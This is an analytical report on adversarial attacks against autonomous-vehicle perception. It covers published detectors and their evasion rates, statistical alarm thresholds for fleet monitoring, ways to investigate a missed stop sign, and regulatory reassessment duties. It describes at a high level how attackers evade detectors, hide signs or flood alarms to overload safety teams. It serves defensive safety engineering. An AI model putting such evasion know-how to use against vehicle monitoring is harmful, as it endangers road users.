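Researchers have built several detectors that look for contradictions in a vehicle's perception. The headline results are impressive, but the researchers used different measures and mostly tested attacks they had chosen themselves.

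Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare two models that examine the same camera image. One draws boxes around objects and the other marks their outlines. A pair of results matches if the two locations overlap enough and the labels agree. If *m* is the number of matches, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of objects that the two models find, the consistency score simplifies to

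*C* = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

A low score raises an alarm. For the best pairs of models, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.999. AUC is the chance that the detector finds a randomly chosen attacked image more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, not the share of attacks detected. The AUC fell to 0.95 when Chen and colleagues tried an attack designed to make the two models agree.

If the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of clean images, a drop in AUC from 0.999 to 0.95 would reduce the share of attacked images detected from about 98% to about 50%. At that threshold, a camera that takes ten images a second would also produce about six false alarms a minute, unless the software required several suspicious images in a row.

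The score may also be too coarse to reveal a single hidden sign. If a scene contains ten objects and one model misses only the stop sign, *C* is 2 × 9 / (9 + 10), or about 0.95. Clean images scored 0.91 in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, so this scene would look normal. Their main tests altered the whole image, which created errors across many objects. For C2, the company could compare the two models' results at each mapped sign.

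The choice of models could matter too. Chen and colleagues found that similar models made the best pairs, because an attack often fooled both but in different ways. But if a hiding attack makes both models miss the same sign, their outputs agree and the score won't reveal the attack. A company should therefore test hiding attacks before it adopts the pair with the highest AUC.

Chen and colleagues also drove a test vehicle towards a printed, altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The box-drawing model failed at 25 and 20 metres, while the outline model still detected the sign. The detector raised an alert, which the vehicle logged but did not pass to the driving software. A log entry is enough for a fleet SPI, but the demonstration was small and gives no false alarm rate for ordinary driving.

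*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. The paper reports that PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks designed with the detector in mind, with a false positive rate of 5%, and an average of 96% of attacks in real-world tests. Even at those rates, its alarms would be hard to use across a fleet, because if one tracked object in 100,000 were under attack, only about one alarm in 5,000 would be genuine.

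PercepGuard performed worse in other researchers' tests. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), it had an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which an attack made the detector misclassify cars as pedestrians. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), it flagged 4 of 400 scenes with an attack that slightly shifts the boxes around objects without changing their labels. *FlyTrap* (2025), which is about camera-based target tracking rather than cars, reports that an attack designed to keep boxes consistent cut PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, below its usual false alarm rate.

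PercepGuard needs a detected object whose movement and label it can compare, and an attack that successfully hides a stop sign leaves no such object. The method is therefore more relevant when the camera misreads a sign than when it misses the sign completely.

PhySense recognised and corrected over 99% of misclassified objects in its tests. Yu and colleagues also tried it with a Tesla Model 3 on main roads, in residential areas and in car parks. They describe it as "not bulletproof" against attackers who know how it works, although such attackers have to imitate several physical properties at once. PhyScout identifies attacks within 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. That speed would help a vehicle react, but it doesn't show how often the company would have to investigate a false alarm.

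For lidar, some attack detectors use an object's shadow, the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it in the point cloud. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) calculates where each detected object's shadow should fall and checks whether that region looks genuine. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) searches for shadows without a detected object to find obstacles that an attacker has hidden. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares objects with their expected motion and reports a 98% detection success rate and 91% recall for false cars. It leaves smaller objects to future work, so its results would not support a claim about pedestrians.

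A company can use these detectors to control the vehicle or only to collect data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates runtime monitors by how much safety they add and how much they reduce availability when they intervene. The company can set a more sensitive threshold for logging than for braking, because a false alarm that makes a robotaxi brake hard can endanger the traffic behind it, while one in a log takes up an analyst's time.

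### One junction among 20,000

Suppose the fleet passes each of 20,000 junctions 400 times a month, and the camera misses the mapped stop sign on 0.2% of passes. The company would expect an average of 0.8 misses per junction a month, but it finds six at one junction.

If misses are independent and equally likely everywhere, the count at each junction approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least six misses is then

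P(*X* ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ e^(−0.8) 0.8^*k* / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 5,

which is about 0.00018. For a junction that the company had singled out beforehand, this would be strong evidence that something had changed. But the company checks all 20,000 junctions, and 20,000 × 0.00018 gives about 3.7 false alarms in each monthly review.

| Misses in 400 passes that raise an alarm | Expected false alarms across 20,000 junctions |
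|---|---|
| 5 | 28 |
| 6 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.04 |

A threshold of eight would nearly eliminate false alarms, but an attacker could then cause seven misses without triggering an alarm. The right threshold depends on how many alarms the company can investigate and how dangerous a missed sign is at that junction. Counting misses across the whole fleet would not avoid this choice, because the fleet misses about 16,000 signs in eight million passes a month, and six extra misses would be too few to notice in the total.

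Some junctions are more difficult than others, so a threshold based on the fleet's average miss rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose trees or low sun raise the miss rate to 1% at 1,000 of the junctions, while the rate at the other 19,000 is just under 0.16%. The fleet average is still 0.2%, but with a threshold of six, the difficult junctions would produce about 215 false alarms a month and all the others about one. The company therefore needs a baseline for each junction, or at least for groups of junctions with similar visibility.

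If the company keeps updating the separate baselines from recent data, a persistent attack can become part of what counts as normal. The company should compare recent records with an older period in which somebody inspected the sign, and start a new baseline when the camera or detector changes.

A shorter review period can also reduce the number of robotaxis that pass an altered sign before the company notices. At 400 passes a month, about 13 robotaxis pass the junction each day. If the camera misses an altered sign on every pass, the count reaches six in about half a day. If the map fails for one in 100 signs that the camera misses, as in the earlier hypothetical, and those failures are independent, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of the six robotaxis has already driven through. If the company checks the counts only at the end of the month, many more may pass the sign first.

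A second rule could raise an alarm after three misses at one junction in a day. Under the same simple assumptions, it would produce one or two false alarms a month across the fleet and detect a fully effective attack after three passes. It would rarely catch an attack that causes one miss a day, but the monthly count would catch that within a week. The company could run both rules, but it should expect more false alarms than the formula gives, because robotaxis that pass on the same day share the same sun, snow and dirt, so their misses are not independent.

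An attack that lasts a few minutes may affect only one robotaxi, in which case a count of repeated misses cannot reveal it, whatever threshold the company chooses.

### Why an absence of alarms is weak evidence

Suppose the company goes a whole year without an alarm. If the expected number of attacks in that year is *A*, and each has an independent probability *d* of raising an alarm, the chance of no alarms is e^(−*Ad*). Setting this to 5% gives the largest *A* that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

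*A* = 3 / *d* (approximately)

| Chance that an attack raises an alarm (*d*) | Expected attacks that remain possible in a year without alarms |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 3% | 100 |
| 0% | No upper limit |

The company does not know *d*, but it can estimate it for known attacks by adding altered signs to recorded drives or staging attacks on a closed track, then checking whether its indicators respond. The estimate applies only to those attacks and test conditions. Attackers can choose other attacks, and the later tests of PercepGuard show how much a detection rate can change when they do. A company that used the published 99% as *d* could underestimate the possible number of attacks by a factor of 30 or more.

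If nobody attacked, even a perfect detector would leave the claim that the camera can cope with altered signs (C2) largely untested. A year without alarms would be about equally likely whether or not C2 is true, so it would provide almost no evidence either way. Such a record may help the company estimate how often people attempt attacks, but it still needs direct tests to learn whether an attack would work.

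A year with few or no detected attacks does little to justify accepting a confirmed weakness, because a new paper may prompt more attacks.

### The argument for relying on indicators

A company that uses SPIs also claims that its indicators will reveal problems early enough for it to act. UL 4600 and the related literature often leave the argument for that claim implicit, so Ratiu and colleagues wrote it out. In their argument, the company has to define suitable SPIs, collect and analyse violations, and respond to them. They also listed 11 challenges to the argument and proposed eight "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the SPIs themselves are working.

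| Part of the argument | Challenges from Ratiu and colleagues | One of the proposed meta-SPIs |
|---|---|---|
| Define | No set of SPIs is sufficient in an open world; SPIs overlook too many violations; leading SPIs predict poorly; parts of a large safety case have no SPIs | A loss occurs with no earlier violation of a lower-level SPI |
| Collect and analyse | There is too little time before a loss; the cause remains unclear; analysts overlook correlations; other data do not improve the SPIs enough | New violations of an SPI arrive before analysts finish with the earlier ones |
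| Respond | The response is late or ineffective; revised SPIs are no better; restrictions on operation do not prevent losses | Violations of the same SPI continue after the response |

The argument mainly addresses complex systems and changing environments, and an attacker makes several of the challenges harder. Leading indicators work best when small failures come before serious ones. An attacker can practise elsewhere and then target a road sign that is missing from the map, so the first evidence in the fleet's records may be a crash. Only after that crash would the first meta-SPI in the table show that the lower-level indicators were inadequate.

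Another of their meta-SPIs could give an earlier warning. It detects a violation tied to a higher-level claim when the SPIs below that claim show none. If a passenger reports that a robotaxi drove past a stop sign, and the indicators for C2 and C3 recorded no problem, the company has found a gap even though nobody was hurt. This works only if the report reaches the people who maintain the safety case.

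Ratiu and colleagues do not challenge the claim that the company can reliably collect SPI violations, because they consider it less uncertain than the others. Perception attacks give a reason to challenge it. If the camera used for driving also supplies the record of missed signs, an attack on the camera can corrupt that record too. The map protects against this at mapped signs. For other signs, the company needs another source, such as the lidar return from the sign plate or a later survey.

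If the company restricts one junction, an attacker can move to another, and a software update that stops one attack may not stop a modified version. Violations of the same SPI might then stop at the first junction while C2 remains false across the fleet. The meta-SPI for continued violations should therefore cover similar signs elsewhere as well as the original sign.

Some attackers may want to trigger alarms to overload the safety team. Suppose the team can investigate ten alarms a month and normally receives about four. If someone interferes with 20 more signs in a month, long enough to cross the threshold at each, the team ends the month about 14 alarms behind. An alarm from a real attack on a dangerous junction could then wait behind harmless ones. The meta-SPI for unfinished analysis would reveal the backlog, but not its cause.

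Raising the threshold until the workload becomes manageable would make later attacks easier to miss, so the company should keep the threshold where it is and first investigate alarms at junctions with fast cross traffic or a weak map backup. It should also avoid closing junctions automatically after a single alarm, since anyone able to trigger one could then decide where the robotaxis drive. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated their meta-SPIs when they published the pattern, so a company that adopts them should include deliberate false alarms in its own trials.

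## Telling an attack from a fault or an unusual scene

When a robotaxi drives past a stop sign and the log shows that its camera never detected it, the safety team has a field anomaly, an event the safety case did not lead anyone to expect. Someone may have stuck a pattern on the sign, low sun may have washed out the image, or a software update may have introduced an error. These causes look much the same in a count of missed signs.

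### A claim can be in doubt before anyone knows the cause

If the camera missed a sign inside the ODD, that casts doubt on C2, the claim that it detects the sign in time, whether the cause was an attack, a fault or an unusual scene. Even if C2 allows a small failure rate, the miss is a reason to check whether the rate is still that small. If the company waits to find the cause before recording the defeater, C2 stays marked as supported while the fleet keeps driving.

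In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus. It did so before the cause was established. American school buses extend an arm with a stop sign while children get on or off, and maps can't include this sign because it moves with the bus. NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

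Waymo later explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the robotaxis had slowed or stopped for the bus, then moved off because their software determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. The feature behind this was old, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the vehicles predict other road users' intentions. In the claim tree, C1 failed, but C2 may have been true.

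This behaviour caused no crashes. Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. That fits Koopman's view in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025) that acceptable safety excludes behaviour that would justify a recall, even when the overall risk is acceptable.

Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another of its robotaxis passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, apparently for a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, the robotaxi stopped and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms.

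NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the software fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). It has yet to determine what caused them. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Anyone who assumed that the August software release explained every incident would have closed the defeater too early.

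### Why the cause still matters

NHTSA's reasoning from mileage assumes that incidents accumulate as vehicles drive. This is only a rough approximation for software, because some failures are neither random nor independent, as *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out. The assumption doesn't hold at all for attacks, because a person decides when and where they happen.

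About 13 robotaxis pass the junction in the earlier example each day. If glare makes the camera miss the sign on 1% of passes, the company can expect about one miss a week. It can expect 91 if someone has altered the sign so that the camera always misses it. A single miss in the log could have either cause. An attacker can also choose a junction with fast cross traffic, or repeat the attack elsewhere after a road crew replaces the sign.

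Deliberate, repeatable interference of this kind happened in San Francisco in July 2023. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) described a video in which the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed how to disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. A reporter for the local news site Mission Local (2023) then followed four members on their fourth such night in a week. They set out at about 9:30 and had reached their third robotaxi by 10:40.

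The number of cones depended little on how far the robotaxis drove. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the campaign began as a state commission prepared to vote on letting Waymo and Cruise carry passengers at all hours. No one could have predicted the campaign from the companies' driving records from the spring.

These incidents count against a claim that the robotaxi won't stop in traffic without good reason. They don't contradict C1, because a cone on the bonnet doesn't hide a stop sign. Neither company answered KQED's questions about why the cones worked. A cone might block a sensor's view, or the software might correctly detect an object on the bonnet and keep the vehicle stopped. The activists clearly acted on purpose, but the company still needs to know the technical cause to repair the vehicle.

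### How to investigate a missed sign

The most urgent task is to save the data. Besides the list of tracked objects, the team needs the raw camera, lidar and radar recordings with their timestamps, starting well before the 36-metre point. It also needs the versions of the software, map and sensor calibration, and any messages to and from remote staff. Without those messages, the January incident in Austin could have looked like a return of the earlier software fault.

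The company also has to keep its systems from deleting recordings from other robotaxis that passed the junction that day. Outside video is especially valuable because an attack on the robotaxi's camera can't corrupt it. In Austin the school bus had its own external cameras, including some aimed at vehicles that ignore the stop arms. At an ordinary junction, the team could ask nearby shops or other drivers for footage.

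An inspector should also visit the site quickly, since a sticker can be gone by the next morning. Before anyone cleans or replaces the sign, the inspector should photograph it from the height of the robotaxi's cameras and at distances along its approach. The photographs should be taken in the same light, because some attacks work only under headlights at night. Others use invisible near-infrared light, so the inspector should bring the same type of camera the robotaxi carries. If the sign is dangerous, the company should ask the road authority to replace it as soon as the photographs are done and to keep the old plate.

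Curran and colleagues divide perception attacks into indirect ones, which change the scene, and direct ones, which send a false signal into the sensor. A patterned sticker, which is an indirect attack, may still be there when an inspector arrives, whereas a laser pulse, which is a direct attack, leaves nothing at the roadside. An untouched sign is therefore good evidence against a sticker but very weak evidence against a laser.

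Engineers can then replay the recording through other versions of the software. They can also edit the image to remove a suspicious sticker and run the detector again. If the detector now finds the sign, and removing a similar patch elsewhere in the image makes no difference, the sticker probably contributed to the miss. The engineers still would not know why the sticker was there, since someone advertising a band could cause the same miss by accident.

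The comparison with other vehicles often separates the explanations best.

| Evidence | Altered sign | Software fault | Unusual scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other robotaxis' passes | Misses begin suddenly at one sign and last until someone removes the alteration | Misses begin with a software release and occur at many signs | Misses come and go with the sun, weather or traffic |
| Replay in an earlier software version | The result depends on whether the attack transfers to that version | The earlier version detects the sign | Both versions often struggle |
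| Site inspection | A changed plate, perhaps visible only in certain light | An ordinary sign | Glare, leaves, dirt or a worn plate |

None of these patterns is conclusive. An attack designed for the new detector may fail on the old one, so replaying the scene on both can give the same result as a software fault in the new version. The team can tell the two apart by checking whether the new version also misses ordinary signs of the same kind.

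Finally, the team can search the attack literature for a match. The survey by Curran and colleagues is useful here because it sorts attacks by how they reach the sensor, including light projected onto signs, patterned clothing, infrared light, sound and electromagnetic interference. But with a long list of attacks, a chance resemblance is likely. If each of the 20 methods in the review by Khan and colleagues independently had a 5% chance of resembling a given innocent anomaly, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95²⁰). A match should therefore include specific details, such as the distance at which detection fails. The team should also write down what it expects to find at the site before sending anyone.

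### Why strong evidence may still leave an attack unlikely

Suppose one field anomaly in 10,000 is an attack. The team finds that the sign flickered in and out of detection in a way that is 100 times likelier under an attack than under any other cause. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 / 9,999) × 100 ≈ 0.01

so the probability of an attack is still only about 1%.

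A million anomalies would include 100 attacks and 999,900 other events. If the flicker appears in half of the attacks and in 0.5% of the other events, the team will see it in 50 attacks and about 5,000 other events. An analyst who reported an attack every time the flicker appeared would be wrong about 99% of the time.

| How much likelier the evidence is under an attack | Probability if 1 anomaly in 10,000 is an attack | Probability if 1 in 100 is an attack |
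|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 9% | 91% |
| 10,000 times | 50% | 99% |

The last column might apply if the company had just found another altered sign two streets away.

If two independent pieces of evidence are each 100 times more likely under an attack than without one, their combined likelihood ratio is 10,000, which raises an initial probability of about 1 in 10,000 to about 50%. But evidence from the same recording is rarely independent. One patch of glare may cause both flickering and late detection, so multiplying their ratios would count the glare twice.

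A sticker on a sign that the camera missed is limited evidence of an attack, because signs missed for other reasons can have stickers too. If every sign altered in an attack had a sticker, and 5% of signs missed for other reasons did too, a sticker would be only 20 times more likely with an attack than without one. A sticker that matches a published attack pattern would be much stronger evidence, because such a pattern would hardly ever appear by chance.

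The starting figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and no company could measure it well without a record of confirmed attacks. It could also change suddenly, as it did for cones in San Francisco. A 1% chance of an attack is too low to justify announcing one, but it may still justify a site visit. If the company visited 100 such sites, it would expect to find one attack, and it would also find overgrown hedges and worn signs.

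The other 99% of cases don't support C2, because the camera still missed the sign, for some other reason. If investigators can't determine the cause, the correct entry is "cause unknown", and the defeater stays open.

### Which known events were deliberate

People placed the cones in San Francisco deliberately. Waymo attributed the school bus incidents that led to its December 2025 recall to its own software, and according to the preliminary account of the January incident, a remote worker gave a wrong answer. Neither explanation involves an attack. The causes of the other incidents after the fix are still under investigation.

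The researchers' false stop signs on posters and clothing were also deliberate, but the vehicles that stopped for them were simulated. In traffic, an appearing attack could resemble phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into complaints of phantom braking in Tesla cars. A driver's complaint can establish that the car braked, but the driver usually can't tell whether the camera reacted to a shadow, a bridge or a printed sign.

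As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a published adversarial pattern designed to fool a perception model against an autonomous vehicle in ordinary traffic. There also appears to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone aiming a laser or another false signal at the sensors of a robotaxi in service. The cones are the clearest example of deliberate interference, and using them required no knowledge of the perception software.

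### What the incident forms ask

This absence is less reassuring because official forms have no question about interference. The federal reporting order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers only crashes, meaning impacts that cause or allegedly cause damage, injury or death. It doesn't cover a robotaxi that drives past an altered stop sign without hitting anything or contributing to someone else's crash.

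For crashes that do count, companies do not appear to be asked specifically about suspected interference. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data collected under the earlier version of the order, opens with 41 fields on subjects such as the vehicle, its software, its permits and its operator, none of which concerns interference. The current order lists nine fields that a company must update if it learns something new about a serious crash. Eight cover facts such as damage, airbags and the availability of data. The ninth is the narrative, a free description of the crash, so a later discovery of tampering would most naturally go there.

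Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that this can remove critical details about how a crash happened. Those details could include a mention of a suspicious sticker.

California's forms seem no more direct. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* page offers templates for braking events, collisions, system failures, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, but none named for interference. A robotaxi disabled by a cone might be reported under immobilised vehicles, along with those that stopped because of a fault. An older state collision form, which Waymo (2018) filled in after a crash with a motorcycle, includes boxes for weather, lighting and "vision obscurement". The last could cover glare or a dirty windscreen as easily as a deliberate obstruction.

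## Who must reassess deployed vehicles, and what triggers the duty

Whether a robotaxi company has to act on a published attack, such as a paper about altered stop signs, depends on where the company operates and which standards it follows. Some rules require the company to look for new threats, while others apply only after an event on the road or once the company knows that its vehicles have a defect. A paper may come out years before anyone tries the attack on a street, and therefore before any resulting crash report reaches a regulator.

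A reassessment is a documented check of whether the safety case's claims still hold for vehicles already on the road. It may show that nothing needs to change, so a duty to reassess is less demanding than a duty to repair.

### Voluntary standards

UL 4600, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 bind a company only when it claims to follow them, signs a contract that requires them, or uses them to satisfy a regulator.

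A developer that follows UL 4600 has to keep the safety case current and update it with field experience, including violations of safety performance indicators (SPIs). The standard sets no general deadline in days. The safety case also has to address tampered signs, so if a paper exposes a gap in that part of the argument, the safety case no longer meets the standard, even though a published attack is not a field event. This follows from the standard's general requirements, since it has no explicit rule about research papers.

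ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity, comes closer to such a rule. It describes four continuing activities:

1. **Monitoring.** The company collects security information from chosen sources, which can include researchers, and sorts it using criteria set in advance.
2. **Event evaluation.** If the information is relevant to one of its products, the company checks whether it reveals a weakness.
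3. **Vulnerability analysis.** The company works out whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, and how easily.
4. **Vulnerability management.** The company decides how to treat the risk and follows it up.

If the company had listed sign recognition among its monitoring criteria, it would pick up the earlier paper on near-infrared light. It would then check the cameras for an infrared filter as part of event evaluation.

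The standard is about protecting what the vehicle does as well as its electronics, and it doesn't make network access a condition. A company would therefore have a weak argument that a sticker on a public sign is not a cybersecurity matter because nobody has broken into the vehicle's electronics. However, the standard doesn't name altered signs, so the point isn't settled.

ISO 21448, which covers functional shortcomings rather than faults, includes monitoring in the field for hazardous conditions that the developer didn't know about, then evaluating the risk. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats, so an altered sign can go unassessed if the security team finds no intrusion and the safety team treats the alteration as a deliberate attack outside its standard.

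The company can avoid this by asking whether its detector also misses signs with ordinary stickers or graffiti. If a few small marks make the detector fail, the detector has a limitation that falls under ISO 21448, whoever made the marks. This reasoning applies less well to lidar spoofing, because well-timed laser pulses don't occur by accident.

### UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) legally requires vehicle manufacturers to carry out continual monitoring in the countries that apply it. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules are used well beyond Europe. Manufacturers need a certificate for their cyber security management system before an authority will approve a new type of vehicle. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't use this approval system.

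Under paragraph 7.2.2.2, the manufacturer must have processes to keep its risk assessment current and to monitor for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities. It must also assess whether its security measures still work against newly identified threats. These duties apply even if there has been no crash and no attack on the manufacturer's own vehicles. Paragraph 7.2.2.4 makes the monitoring continual and extends it to vehicles after their first registration. The duty continues after production ends, until no vehicle of that type remains in operation.

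The manufacturer also has to show how it manages its dependence on suppliers. A manufacturer that buys its sign recognition from a supplier therefore has good reason to ask whether that supplier's product was in the unnamed car that failed the stop sign tests.

Paragraph 7.2.2.3 requires the manufacturer to mitigate threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", without setting a number of days. Under paragraph 7.4, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring at least once a year and confirm that its measures are still effective. The authority can order the manufacturer to correct measures that no longer work, and can withdraw the certificate if the report or the response is inadequate. The yearly report is too late a deadline for responding to a threat, because at 13 robotaxis a day, about 4,700 would pass the junction in the earlier example between reports.

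These duties apply to a perception attack only if it counts as a cyber threat. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which suggests that the attack must act on the vehicle itself. The regulation's list of threats, in Annex 5, has three entries that come close to sensor deception.

| Entry in Annex 5 | Perception attack it might cover | Difficulty |
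|---|---|---|
| 4.1: Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation | False position signals, which could undermine C3 | A road sign is not a message sent over a communication channel |
| 16.3: Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Laser pulses fired into a lidar | The entry falls under manipulation of the vehicle's connectivity |
| 32.1: Manipulation of information collected by a sensor | An altered stop sign | The example is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor, under a heading about physical manipulation of systems |

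The countermeasure listed for entry 32.1 is to prevent and detect unauthorized access, which does not protect against a sticker on a public sign. But the annex is a minimum, so the manufacturer must also consider "other relevant threats" and find another measure if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

There is therefore a good case that the regulation covers lidar spoofing, since the attacker sends a signal into an electronic component. Whether it covers the altered stop sign is arguable. An approval authority could cite entry 32.1 and the open-ended wording, while a manufacturer could cite the definition and argue that its electronics worked as designed.

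### EU rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU has a separate regulation for vehicles that drive themselves, and it applies more directly to the stop sign case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) binds manufacturers seeking EU approval for the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, such as a robotaxi that works in a predefined area. It requires the ADS to respond appropriately to traffic signs and obey local traffic rules.

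The regulation's cybersecurity clause only requires protection from unauthorised access in line with Regulation 155, and a sticker attack involves no such access. Its safety provisions are broader, covering hazards from missed detections and from disturbances such as sunlight or infrastructure, whether or not someone caused them deliberately.

The manufacturer must keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime and have processes to manage its safety and continued compliance. The regulation says these processes should cover, for example, worn sensors and new traffic scenarios. A paper that describes a new kind of altered sign could reasonably count as a new scenario, but the regulation doesn't mention research or set a deadline in days for the lifetime requirement. If the manufacturer's own tests then reveal a serious risk, the EU's general vehicle approval law requires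 it to inform the authorities immediately.

The European Commission revised these rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, added provisions for automated valet parking and removed earlier limits on the number of vehicles that authorities can approve. Neither change is about published attacks, although a weakness shared by every vehicle is more serious in a larger fleet.

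### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a separate 1998 agreement, who write the regulation's content into their own law. The session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation (*ADS*, 2026), list twelve parties voting for the technical regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States.

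Neither set of rules binds a robotaxi company yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. It would enter into force on the day of adoption, at about the end of January 2027, which is later than the roughly one month given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. For the technical regulation, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin its own national process. A party may adopt all or part of the text, and must explain in writing why if it finds that it can't.

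A Japanese official explained in a session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), that both sets rely more on three general obligations than on driving tests with a pass mark. These require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a safety case, and a programme for monitoring and reporting on vehicles in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft technical regulation, describes the safety case as the regulation's "center of gravity" and as closely linked to the monitoring.

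Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* states that manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences". A paper is not an occurrence in the fleet, so it is unlikely to trigger a report. But the company will have told an authority that the claims in its safety case hold, and a paper that undermines the evidence for C2 gives the company a reason to recheck them. How far rechecking is a legal duty will depend on how authorities interpret the rules.

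In April 2026 the European Commission proposed new wording for an explanation of reportable occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposal would clarify the link from monitoring and analysis to system updates, and delete the word "expected" so that the passage wouldn't suggest an obligation.

Draft guidance on cybersecurity reports may matter more for new research. The draft currently lists a "safety-relevant ECU compromised" as reportable (an ECU, or electronic control unit, is one of the vehicle's onboard computers). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed change would replace this entry with any cybersecurity threat "identified" to such a unit. A threat would then be reportable once the company learned of it, even if no one had carried out an attack.

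Even so, the new wording does not clearly cover a sticker on a road sign. The computer that runs the robotaxi's perception software receives an accurate image of the altered sign and misreads it, so it is doubtful that the threat is to the computer. The proposal also ties reports to Regulation 155 where that regulation applies, which brings back the same uncertainty. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date.

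Governments proposed further amendments in October 2026 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The European Commission wants feedback loops so that findings lead to corrective action and a review of the approval, as well as recovery plans for fleet-wide failures. It also wants to divide responsibilities between the manufacturer and the operator. The UK has pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, which is a serious flaw because the term determines what triggers a report.

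The division of responsibilities matters when one company builds the robotaxis and another runs them. The operator can immediately stop sending vehicles through a junction, but only the developer can test the detector against a new attack. If the duty falls on only one of them, the other may have no obligation to share what it knows.

### The United Kingdom

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a named company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally without a person in control. A robotaxi service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The government must itself monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and it can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

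The duty therefore arises when there is doubt that the vehicle still passes the Act's test, whatever the cause. A robotaxi that fails to stop at an altered stop sign may be neither safe nor legal. But the Act doesn't mention research papers, and it leaves much of the detail to regulations, including what companies must report and when. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

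### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so federal oversight happens mainly after sale. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must report it to NHTSA within five working days of that decision. It must also tell the owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself. Waymo's recalls show that the law covers robotaxi software.

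The five days don't run while a company is reading a paper or testing its cameras, and defect law contains no general duty to search the literature. This gives the company an incentive not to look for problems, since it can't decide that something is a defect if it has never tested for it. A federal court limited that incentive in a 1983 case against General Motors, holding that a manufacturer can't escape its duty by declining to reach a conclusion. Regulation 155 avoids the problem more directly by making monitoring compulsory.

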